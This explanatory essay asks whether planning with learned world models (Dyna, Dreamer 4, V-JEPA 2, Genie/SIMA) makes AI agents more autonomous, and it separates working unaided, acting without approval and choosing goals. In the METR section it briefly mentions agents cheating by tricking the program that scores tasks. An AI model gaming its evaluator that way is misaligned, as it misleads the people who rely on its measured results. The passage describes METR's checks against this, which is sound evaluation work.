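# Does planning with a world model make AI agents more autonomous?

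## What planning with a world model is, and three meanings of autonomy

An AI agent is any system that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a large language model that operates a computer. A world model predicts how those surroundings will change if the agent takes a certain action. An agent plans with a world model by predicting what would probably follow from several possible courses of action, scoring the predicted results and choosing the course with the best score. Researchers and journalists often call this imagination, a word that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used for its game-playing agents in 2017. They also often describe it as a step toward autonomous AI. But "autonomous" has at least three meanings, and an agent can become more autonomous in one sense without becoming more autonomous in the other two.

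### The loop and its parts

An agent and its environment form a loop. The agent receives an observation (camera pixels, a sensor reading, the text of a web page) and takes an action. The action changes the environment, and the next observation shows part of the change. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard notation. At step t, the environment is in a state s, which is a full description of the situation. The agent usually cannot see the state, so it sees only an observation o and chooses an action a. For example, a kitchen robot might observe only the front of a cupboard, while the state also includes what is inside.

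The simplest way for an agent to turn observations into actions is a policy, written π(a | h, g). A policy is a rule that takes the history h of what the agent has observed and done so far, together with its task g, and returns a probability for each possible action a. It doesn't have to represent what an action will lead to.

A world model estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment's next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Because the true state is hidden, learned world models generally predict the next observation or a compressed internal summary of the situation instead.

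Prediction alone does not select anything, so the agent also needs an objective, a score that ranks the predicted futures. The usual one is a sum of rewards, numbers that measure how well each step serves the task, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. Planners can use other objectives instead. For example, a robot arm's planner may score a future by how far the predicted final position is from the desired one.

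A rollout is an imagined sequence of actions and their predicted results, and its horizon is the number of steps it covers. To plan, the agent generates rollouts for different action sequences, adds up the score of each and picks the best. In a common version, model predictive control, the agent carries out only the first action of that sequence, then plans again from the new observation. As Zhu notes, this helps contain prediction errors because each real observation corrects the starting point of the next plan.

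### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later. Action B gives a reward of 5 two steps from now and nothing before then. With a discount of 0.9 per step, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05. The agent's calculation includes that 4.05 only if its horizon is long enough to reach the later reward.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
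|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 4.05 | B |

Here, the decision changes only when the agent plans three steps ahead instead of one or two. A longer horizon helps only when the consequences that matter fall within it.

Several things besides the horizon can change the agent's choice. With a discount factor below about 0.45, even the agent that looks three steps ahead takes A, because the 5 is discounted to less than 1. If the world model gives the reward of 5 only a one-in-five chance, B's expected value falls to 0.81 and the agent again takes A. The model's predictions are separate from the objective that scores them, and either can be wrong while the other is right. If the model predicts the reward with certainty but the true chance is one in five, the agent takes B and gets less on average than it would from A. If somebody changes the objective so that the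 5 counts as −5, the agent takes A, even with the same model and horizon.

An agent can also learn to choose B without planning ahead. A model-free agent, one built and trained without a separate world model, can learn this by trial and error. Attempts that begin with B end with more reward, so training strengthens that choice. Or the agent can learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come from each state. The state just after B would have a value of 4.5, and an agent that looks one step ahead and uses that value also arrives at 4.05. So far-sighted behaviour does not prove that an agent is planning. If B's reward drops to 1 and the world model is updated to reflect this, a planner switches to A at its next decision, while a model-free agent generally needs new experience to unlearn B.

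### Before acting, or only in training

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of planning with a world model. In decision-time planning, the agent consults the model to improve the action it is about to take. In background planning, the agent uses the model to improve itself between interactions with the real environment. A chess program that searches through continuations before each move uses decision-time planning, as does MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and searches through it. Dreamer, a family of agents, uses background planning. Its world model generates imagined sequences to train a policy, which then acts without consulting the model.

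The main tradeoff is between speed and flexibility. Decision-time planning concentrates computation on the current situation, which suits chess, where a program has seconds or minutes per move. A trained policy selects an action immediately, and some systems use both methods.

Someone checking a decision-time planner can, at least in principle, query the model it plans with. With background planning, the model may be gone by the time the agent is deployed, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that the policy can keep biases it learned from imagined experience. They also describe a third use, in which the model serves only to test the agent by simulating how candidate policies would behave.

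Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, usually reserve the term "decision-time planning" for agents that interact with an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops this requirement so that its definition also covers implicit planning, in which a network has learned to predict and weigh consequences internally although nobody built a planner into it. Saying that an agent "has no world model" therefore describes only its design, and its network may still have learned to plan.

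### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thought works by modelling reality. An engineer, for instance, can test a bridge design in the mind instead of building it and sending a train over it. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, choose the best and respond to events before they happened. Craik thought this would make its reactions "fuller, safer, and more competent". He added that a model need not look like the thing it models. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a set of pulleys on levers that resembled the sea only in how its oscillations added up.

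Around 1990 several researchers built learning systems based on this idea. Schmidhuber (1990), in *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments*, trained one neural network to model the environment, including its rewards, and used it to help a second network, the controller, choose actions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system ran both networks forward together for a fixed number of steps and adjusted the controller to reduce the predicted "pain", without taking any real action during the process. Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) describes these as "mental" trials that need few resources, and credits earlier, simpler systems of the same kind. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, had one network propose a plan, refined the plan through a chain of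 learned models, and tried the method on a robotics task and on balancing a pole.

Richard Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, which alternates real steps with hypothetical ones drawn from a learned world model and applies the same learning rule to both. By current definitions, Dyna does background planning, since a fast policy picks each real move. In a maze of 6 by 9 squares, the system with 100 hypothetical steps for every real one had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without hypothetical steps, progress was far slower, because each early trip taught the system only one more move back from the goal. In a second experiment, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, and only the version with a built-in bonus for retrying long-neglected actions found it. The others kept practising in a model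 that contained no shortcut.

### How loosely people now use the term

People have since applied the term "world model" to systems that no agent plans with. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no generally accepted definition. It gives the example of a video generator that scores well on realism and is called a world model, although it cannot predict the effect of an action.

A world model, in the sense used here, estimates p(next observation | history, action), whereas a plain video predictor estimates p(next observation | past observations), with no place for the action. Zhu explains that such a predictor in effect averages over whatever behaviour its training videos contain. If it is trained on dashboard recordings and shown a car approaching a red light, it will predict that the car stops, because drivers nearly always stop. A planner needs to know what happens if the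 car does not brake, and this model has no input for specifying that action.

Interactive generators are an intermediate case. Google's Genie systems produce a scene that responds to the user's controls, so they take actions as input. That makes them world models of a kind, though their usefulness to a planner depends on how long their predictions stay accurate. The newspaper Mint reported that Project Genie, which Google released in January 2026, ran for at most 60 seconds before its simulations began to degrade.

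A hand-written simulator takes actions as input, but people wrote its rules, whereas a learned model extracts them from data. An agent can plan with either one. A chess program, for example, can use the rules of chess, typed in by a programmer, as its world model. But the two need different checks. Wang and colleagues observe that a physics simulator can come with stated assumptions about where it is valid, while where a learned model is valid depends on what its data covered and how well it generalises beyond them.

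The best-known recent attempt to sort out the vocabulary is World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the start-up of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. It divides the systems now sold or published as world models by their output:

- Renderers output observations, in practice pixels for people to look at. Video generators belong here, and World Labs puts Genie 3 here too.
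- Simulators output state: geometry and physics that a program or an architect can compute with.
- Planners output actions. Given an observation and a goal, they return what the agent should do next.

The scheme is useful for reading product announcements, with two cautions. First, the essay ranks the simulator as the most consequential of the three, and World Labs sells tools for building three-dimensional worlds. Second, and more important here, the essay's "planner" category includes some systems that do not plan. The category covers vision-language-action models, networks that turn a camera image and an instruction into a robot's movements. Zhu notes that many of these, such as the robot controllers RT-2 and OpenVLA, do not explicitly model how the environment responds, so they are policies that do not compare possible futures. A headline about a robot with a new "world model" may therefore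 describe a system that does not look ahead.

Some people also apply the term loosely to language models. Mint quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as equating training a large language model with "learning a world model". Such a model may well have learned a lot about how the world behaves. Wang and colleagues set a stricter test, under which broad competence does not count unless the system predicts the results of actions and those predictions affect decisions.

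### Three meanings of autonomy

The answer also depends on what "autonomous" means. Suppose an agent keeps a hospital stockroom supplied by reading the stock levels and writing orders to suppliers. The hospital has given it the task of holding two weeks' supply of everything at the lowest cost, and a pharmacist signs each order before it goes out.

*Working unaided for longer* means the agent runs for more time before somebody has to step in. Suppose it reorders whenever a shelf runs low, and every few days the staff have to deal with a shortage because deliveries slow down around holidays. Engineers then add a world model of demand and delivery times, and the agent plans six weeks ahead. It now runs for a month before the staff have to step in. The pharmacist still signs every order, and the task is the same.

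*Acting without approval* is a matter of permission. If the hospital stopped requiring a signature on orders from the first, short-sighted version of the agent but left its software unchanged, the agent would predict no better and cause just as many shortages. But its orders would reach suppliers before any person had seen them.

*Choosing one's own goals* concerns who sets the objective. The hospital could keep the signature requirement and the poor forecasting but let the agent choose the stockroom's goal, which might be reducing waste rather than preventing shortages. That agent would need help every few days and couldn't order anything by itself, but it would have a kind of independence that the other two lack.

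Choosing means is different from choosing goals. A planner that finds a second supplier of gloves has set itself an intermediate target, but the hospital's objective determined what counted as a good target. Designers of planning agents mostly assume that the goal is given. Zhu explicitly assumes that the task is provided. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a leading advocate of world models, told Mint that he wants a system to find the actions that best accomplish "a task that I'm setting". Schmidhuber's early design was a partial exception. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it added a reward for curiosity, which drew the controller toward situations its model predicted badly. Such an agent chooses where to explore, but a person still wrote the reward formula that guides its choice.

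In this notation, planning changes how the agent gets from a task g to an action a. It does not set g or determine whether a person checks the action before it reaches the environment. In principle, then, it should affect only the first kind of autonomy. In practice, a manager who has watched an agent run for a month without a mistake may well stop requiring approval for its actions, so a gain in the first kind can lead people to grant the second. And where planning is implicit, the network may pursue a different objective from the one its designers wrote down.

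Which of the three kinds of autonomy does planning change, and by how much? Some researchers think a world model is the missing step toward autonomous agents, while others think independence comes from training, tools and permission. Researchers also disagree about safety. Some think planning far ahead is what makes an agent dangerous, and others think an explicit planner is easier to keep safe.

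## The view that a world model is the missing step toward autonomous agents

Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of this view. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent built around a learned world model and described designing and training such models as arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the coming decades. He left Meta in November 2025, arguing that the large AI companies' focus on language models would lead them to a dead end, and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris the following month. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop world models and will probably have nothing to sell for about five years. Google DeepMind and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs are also investing in world models, mostly as places where agents can practise.

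### What an agent would gain

LeCun compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with a machine-learning system, which may go through millions of trials in simulation and still drive less reliably. He suggests that the teenager has learned how heavy objects move from years of watching the world, and so can predict that taking a bend too fast will end in a skid. A system without a model of how the world works may need thousands of trials to learn this. An agent that could get most of its knowledge by watching would need far fewer trials of its own.

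A world model could also help an agent avoid mistakes that can't be undone. An agent that learns only from results has to make such a mistake at least once, but one with a world model can predict the outcome before acting. This works only if the model predicts the accident, and accidents are rare in most training data.

A world model can also be reused across tasks. A kitchen responds to actions in the same way whether the task is to cook or to clean, so a planner given a new objective can search for new actions without further training. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says that language models, by contrast, need training for every situation they may encounter and fail on the many rare questions their training left out. He allows that some systems now generate many candidate answers and score them, which he counts as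 a primitive kind of search. That is a large concession, because many language-model agents now work this way and also run code to test their answers. His contrast therefore holds best for a language model that answers in a single pass.

All of these gains let an agent work unaided for longer. The hospital's stockroom agent, for example, could switch from saving money to reducing waste without help from the engineers. But the hospital would still choose the goal and decide whether a pharmacist signs the orders. LeCun expects AI systems to work like a staff of research assistants and says, "We will still tell them what to work on".

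### LeCun's design, module by module

LeCun's agent has six modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), an early summary of the design, uses the example of a cook making crêpes to explain part of it. A crêpe-making robot can illustrate the rest.

- The configurator receives the task and adjusts the other five modules to suit it.
- The perception module estimates the current state from the sensors and keeps what matters for the task, such as where the pan is and how much batter is left.
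- The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions. It can return several possible futures, since the pan may or may not be hot enough.
- The cost module turns each state into one number, which LeCun calls energy. The higher the number, the worse the state. The designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, which might rise when the robot gets too close to a flame or runs low on power. The other part, the critic, learns to predict intrinsic costs that will come later, so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything to the end.
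- The short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the critic learns from these records.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen action to the motors.

In what LeCun calls Mode-2, the agent plans before it acts. Perception supplies the starting state s[0] and the actor proposes actions a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model predicts the resulting states one after another, and the cost module adds up their costs:

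F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor then changes the actions to lower F. Because every module is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a slight change in each action would change F and adjust all the actions to reduce it. It repeats this until it has a low-cost plan, then acts and replans, as in model predictive control. Engineers have long used that procedure with equations they wrote themselves, but in LeCun's version the agent learns the world model and part of the cost function. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, also calls the learned world model the key difference.

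Mode-2 is decision-time planning. It is slow and ties up the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan for just one complex task at a time. In Mode-1, a policy picks the action directly. The agent can train this policy to reproduce the actions that its planner chose. A skill that first needed careful planning then becomes a habit, which the agent performs without consulting the world model.

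For long tasks, LeCun proposes several levels of world model. Nobody can predict the exact movements of a cook's hands several minutes ahead, but it is much easier to predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and ladle the batter into a pan. The upper level therefore predicts in coarse steps, and each step becomes a sub-goal for the level below, down to the motor commands.

In the 2022 paper, LeCun describes behaviour driven by "intrinsic objectives" instead of external rewards. The designers set these objectives by writing the intrinsic cost, and the agent sets only its own sub-goals. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay unchanged by learning so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift, and his safety argument also depends on this. The design was far from complete. Meta AI listed training the critic and building the configurator among the problems researchers still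 had to solve. Experiments since then have tested parts of the design, mainly the world model and the planner.

### Dreamer: practice inside the model

Dreamer, DeepMind's family of background planners, offers the clearest test of whether a world model can replace real trials. Its learning loop has four steps:

1. A network encodes each image, together with what the agent has recently seen and done, as a compact set of numbers z, called a latent state.
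2. A second network learns from recorded experience to predict the next latent state and the reward from z and an action a. The agent can then imagine a step without drawing the image.
3. The policy starts from a recorded situation and picks an action, the model predicts the result, the policy picks again, and so on to the end of the rollout.
4. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less.

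The expectation in step 4 comes from a learned value function, which also estimates rewards after the rollout ends. If it predicts 3 for some state and the imagined sequence yields 4, the difference is +1 and the policy becomes more likely to choose the actions in that sequence. In earlier versions of Dreamer, the agent then acted in the real environment, added the new experience to its records and repeated the loop.

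Minecraft became the standard test. Each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data. Every agent trained this way found them within 100 million steps in the game. World models are meant to reduce the number of trials an agent needs, and this is still a lot, though trials are easy to run in a video game.

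In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, using a fixed set of recordings and no play in the game itself. To get a diamond, the agent had to choose more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions from raw pixels. First, the world model learned to predict the recorded video, which it can do largely from footage with no record of the player's key presses. Next, the policy learned to copy the recorded actions while another part of the network learned to predict rewards. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, while the main network stayed frozen and a penalty kept the policy close to the behaviour it had copied.

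Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds by learning from recordings alone. It did substantially better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings, with a hundredth of the data. So an agent can learn a long task without any real trials of its own. But someone else has to do the task first, and a company that wanted to train a warehouse robot this way would need to record a lot of warehouse work. Obtaining a diamond once is also much easier than obtaining one every time, and the company would need something closer to that reliability.

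Hafner and colleagues also have robots in mind, because a half-trained robot can do damage while it explores. Their method removes that danger from training, but it does less to prevent mistakes after deployment, because the finished policy acts without checking its choices against the model.

The discount factor in Dreamer 4's objective shows how much the agent depends on being given tasks. The factor is 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value, and one 20,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. The reward for getting a diamond at the end of the game is therefore too heavily discounted to guide the agent's first moves. Instead, the policy learns a set of separate tasks and receives the current one as an input.

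### V-JEPA 2: planning on real robots

Dreamer 4 learned to play a video game, while Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun worked on, planned the movements of real robot arms. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's design for a world model that predicts a summary of a scene instead of its pixels. The summary can leave out details that nobody can predict, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a video of a field. But Zhu points out that if the encoder gives every scene the same summary, the predictions are perfect but useless, so training needs some safeguard against this collapse.

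Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained a network with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding patches of the picture so that it learned to predict summaries of the missing parts. This stage used no information about actions. They then froze that network and trained a smaller one, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the next summary from the current one and the robot arm's movement, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings from a public dataset. They used about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, which is close to LeCun's idea of learning largely by observation.

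A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The planner uses the world model to look for the movements whose predicted outcome comes closest to that picture, starts carrying them out, and then plans again. Assran and colleagues tested this decision-time planning on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms grasped unfamiliar objects and moved them to new places without rewards or task-specific training.

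Each new picture gives the planner a new goal, so this result directly supports the claim that a planner can take on new goals without retraining. The tasks were short, such as grasping an object or picking it up and placing it, and the planner was given its sub-goals. In LeCun's full design, the upper level of the world model would produce them. Until a system can do that, a person has to help with each longer task, and the gain in autonomy is small.

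Researchers have since worked on both parts of the system. Zhu describes LeWorldModel, which prevents collapse by pushing the summaries toward a standard bell-curve distribution, so the encoder and the predictor can learn together from the start. *LePlanner* (2026) proposes an "amortized" controller for world models, a network that learns to produce plans so the agent doesn't have to search for each one from scratch. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) uses V-JEPA's summaries as the basis for world-action models, which learn prediction and action together. Such work makes planners harder to distinguish from policies, as LeCun foresaw when he proposed turning plans into habits.

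### Genie and SIMA: generated worlds as training grounds

Google DeepMind makes a different case for world models, arguing that an agent must practise in a great many environments to be able to handle any environment, and that people can't build them all by hand. Its Genie 3 model generates interactive worlds on request, and its SIMA agent follows instructions in three-dimensional games. DeepMind has placed SIMA in worlds that Genie 3 generated and asked it to reach goals there. For SIMA 2, presented in November 2025, a Gemini language model proposed practice tasks and scored the attempts, so the agent could improve with little human help.

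SIMA doesn't use Genie to predict outcomes before it acts, so this is practice in a simulator and belongs with background planning. SIMA also comes closer than the other systems to choosing its own goals, since an AI model picks its practice tasks. But people designed the training scheme, and users give the finished agent its instructions.

The value of such practice depends on how faithful the worlds are. Hafner and colleagues, who also work at DeepMind, write that models like Genie 3 still do not reliably reproduce the precise physics of objects or game mechanics, which limits their use for training agents. They add that these models often need many processors to run one scene in real time, while Dreamer 4's world model needs only one. Zhu explains that the original Genie learned its own set of controls from unlabelled video, but that connecting such controls to commands a real machine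 can carry out is still difficult.

Fei-Fei Li argues that an agent needs a dependable grasp of three-dimensional geometry and physics before it can act in a room, and that language models, which learn about the world from descriptions, lack one. World Labs emphasizes simulators for this reason.

| System | When the agent uses the world model | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's Mode-2 | Before acting (decision-time planning) | A task from outside, plus costs fixed by the designers |
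| Dreamer 4 | In training only | A task given as input |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Before acting (decision-time planning) | A picture of the desired result |
| SIMA in Genie worlds | In practice only | Users, or a Gemini model during practice |

### A proof that general agents contain world models

These experiments show that a world model can help. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved the stronger claim that an agent that does well enough at enough multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design.

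The proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that stay the same over time, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, takes a goal as input and acts without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

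The agent also has to be competent, though not perfect. Its chance of success on every goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, a requirement called the regret bound. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 90% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

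√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the error can be as large as 0.2 for goals of depth 11, so the estimate could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4. For goals of depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.02. An agent that maintains the same δ on longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model. This holds even for an agent that fails often, since with δ = 0.9 the bound at depth 1,001 is only about 0.06.

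A tester can extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a supplier has a 0.2 chance of delivering to the hospital stockroom the next day, and the tester wants to recover that number. The tester tells the agent to place ten orders and end up with either at most r next-day deliveries or more than r. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two outcomes, and because it can't influence the supplier, it should pick the likelier one. When r is 1, it should pick "more than one", which has a 62% chance. When r is 2, it should switch to "at most two", which has a 68% chance. A switch at two out of ten gives an estimate of 0.2. A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, which causes the error in the estimate. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the tester gets a complete world model without looking inside the network.

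Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents did not meet the theorem's competence condition, since each failed completely at some goals. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state at the next step, but not whether the chance is 90% or 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy that contains no information about the probabilities, so a world model is necessary only when goals take several steps.

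The theorem gives LeCun's view only limited support, for two reasons. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover the irreversible mistakes that he wants agents to foresee. Its bound is also weak for rare events. With δ = 0.2 and goals of depth 101, the error for an outcome with a 1% chance can be about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the chance itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned anything about an accident that rare.

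### The extension to agents that cannot see everything

Real agents rarely see the full state, and many act partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases. The proof now requires δ to be below one half, because an agent with a looser standard could toss a coin at every either-or goal and give nothing away. For goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

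√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With P and δ both at 0.2 and goals of depth 1,001, this is about 0.028, compared with 0.02 in the original theorem. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent is not random. For example, the tester can ask it to choose between three successes in a row and eight failures in a row.

Cifuentes points out that the extension holds even for an agent that sees nothing. The goals refer to the true state of the environment and have no time limit, so a blind agent can place its bet and then wander at random until it has made the required number of attempts. It may reach the goal without knowing it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could achieve them perfectly while knowing nothing about its environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The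 extension therefore supports claims about robots less strongly than its title suggests, since a robot has deadlines and has to work from what its cameras show.

### If every general agent already has one

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They argue that because designers cannot avoid the problem of learning a world model, designers have less reason to build agents without one and more reason to tackle the problem directly.

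A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same proof. If every sufficiently general agent contains a world model, then an agent built without one will acquire it by becoming good at many tasks. Building one in is then only one of several ways to get it, not a missing step. Zhu describes how a language model might acquire one through training. Its training text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can also teach it what actions lead to, and practice in real environments can strengthen that knowledge.

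If we consider only the theorem, the sceptic has the better argument. The proof concerns the information a policy contains and applies equally to every design. Richens and colleagues state that the proof does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. It also does not address permission or the choice of goals, so an agent could meet all the theorem's conditions even if a person assigned every goal and approved every action.

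The case for building in a world model therefore has to rest on efficiency and convenience, where it is stronger. An agent can use an explicit model to plan for any new objective as soon as somebody states it, while a model hidden in a policy is much harder to extract. Even the small test environment has up to 2,000 probabilities (20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states), and the tester needs a series of either-or goals for each. Nobody could do that for a robot that sees through a camera. V-JEPA 2 learned to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements from 62 hours of recordings, and the theorem does not show how much experience a model-free agent would need to learn as much.

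## The view that independence comes from training, tools and permission

Even if every general agent contains a world model, something else may explain why one agent needs help every few minutes and another runs all day. On this view, planning is one of several factors. An agent works unaided for longer because it makes fewer mistakes, fixes more of the ones it makes, remembers what it has tried and has tools for checking its work, and it acts without approval because someone has given it permission. Most of the evidence comes from language-model agents, in which a large language model acts in a loop through tools, code or a computer interface.

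### Why some agents last longer than others

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If engineers raise its reliability to 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time without looking any further ahead. The original agent would also finish about 90% of the time if it learned to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, because that would leave one uncorrected mistake per thousand steps.

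*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers some support for this view. It reports that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than finding the skills or knowledge for single steps. LeCun could reply that an agent that can't string actions together can't plan, so the observation alone doesn't decide between the two views.

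Memory and tools are harder to redescribe as planning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task. Each fix reveals new problems, which make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent needs a good record of its attempts more than it needs to predict ten fixes ahead, because the later problems are still hidden. A coding agent can also run a program to find out whether it works, whereas a robot would have to predict the result. If the program crashes, the agent loses a few seconds and can restore the old version.

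This argument is strongest for software, where trials take little effort and are easy to undo. It is much weaker for a robot carrying hot oil, the kind of case LeCun has in mind.

Training matters too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. In both fields a program can check the answers, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems. Such training rewards any method that produces correct answers, whether or not it involves looking ahead. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

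### Five levels of permission

Permission needs a different scale from competence. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed one with five levels, each named after the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to rate the risk of a company's own agents, traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment by remote control.

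The hospital's stockroom agent could work at any of the five levels:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Places exactly the order that the pharmacist dictates |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and writes orders together with the pharmacist, who can edit them or take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, but asks the pharmacist which products the wards prefer |
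| 4 | Approver | Orders routine supplies alone, and asks for a signature on expensive orders or when it gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Orders everything, while the pharmacist can only monitor it |

The hospital's engineers could move the agent from level 1 to level 5 while keeping the same language model. They would change the agent's instructions, its tools and the rule for when it must stop and ask. A careful hospital could keep an excellent agent at a lower level than a careless hospital gives a bad one.

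Other scales rate an agent by how well it performs or by its own role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, adopts Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without the user's involvement, and capability, which is how well it does on benchmarks. A benchmark score therefore can't establish an agent's level of autonomy, so an evaluator also has to measure how much involvement the agent asks for.

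The five levels do not perfectly separate the kinds of autonomy. At level 4, the agent calls the user when it fails and when a rule requires approval. Better training makes failures rarer, but only a person can remove the rule. If the hospital's log counted both kinds of call as "interventions", a fall in the total could mean that the agent had become more competent or that the pharmacist had stopped asking to see its orders.

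Level 4 also has a practical weakness, because users may lose interest and give meaningless approvals. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent this as an open question. A pharmacist who signs 200 orders a day without reading them is effectively an observer rather than an approver. The scale hardly covers who chooses the goal, and the hospital can still set it even at level 5.

### METR's time horizon

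The best-known measure of how much an agent can do unaided is METR's time horizon. It is unrelated to a planner's horizon, the number of steps in a rollout. METR calculates it in three stages:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length.
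2. The AI agent attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating, such as tricking the program that scores the result.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, so it has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task for a human, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The value of h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 73 seconds. An employer who needs near-perfect work could therefore leave this "two-hour" agent alone with very small jobs. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

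The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on each two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 100-step calculation above is therefore too simple, because some tasks contain an obstacle that stops the agent every time, and making routine steps more reliable wouldn't get the agent past it.

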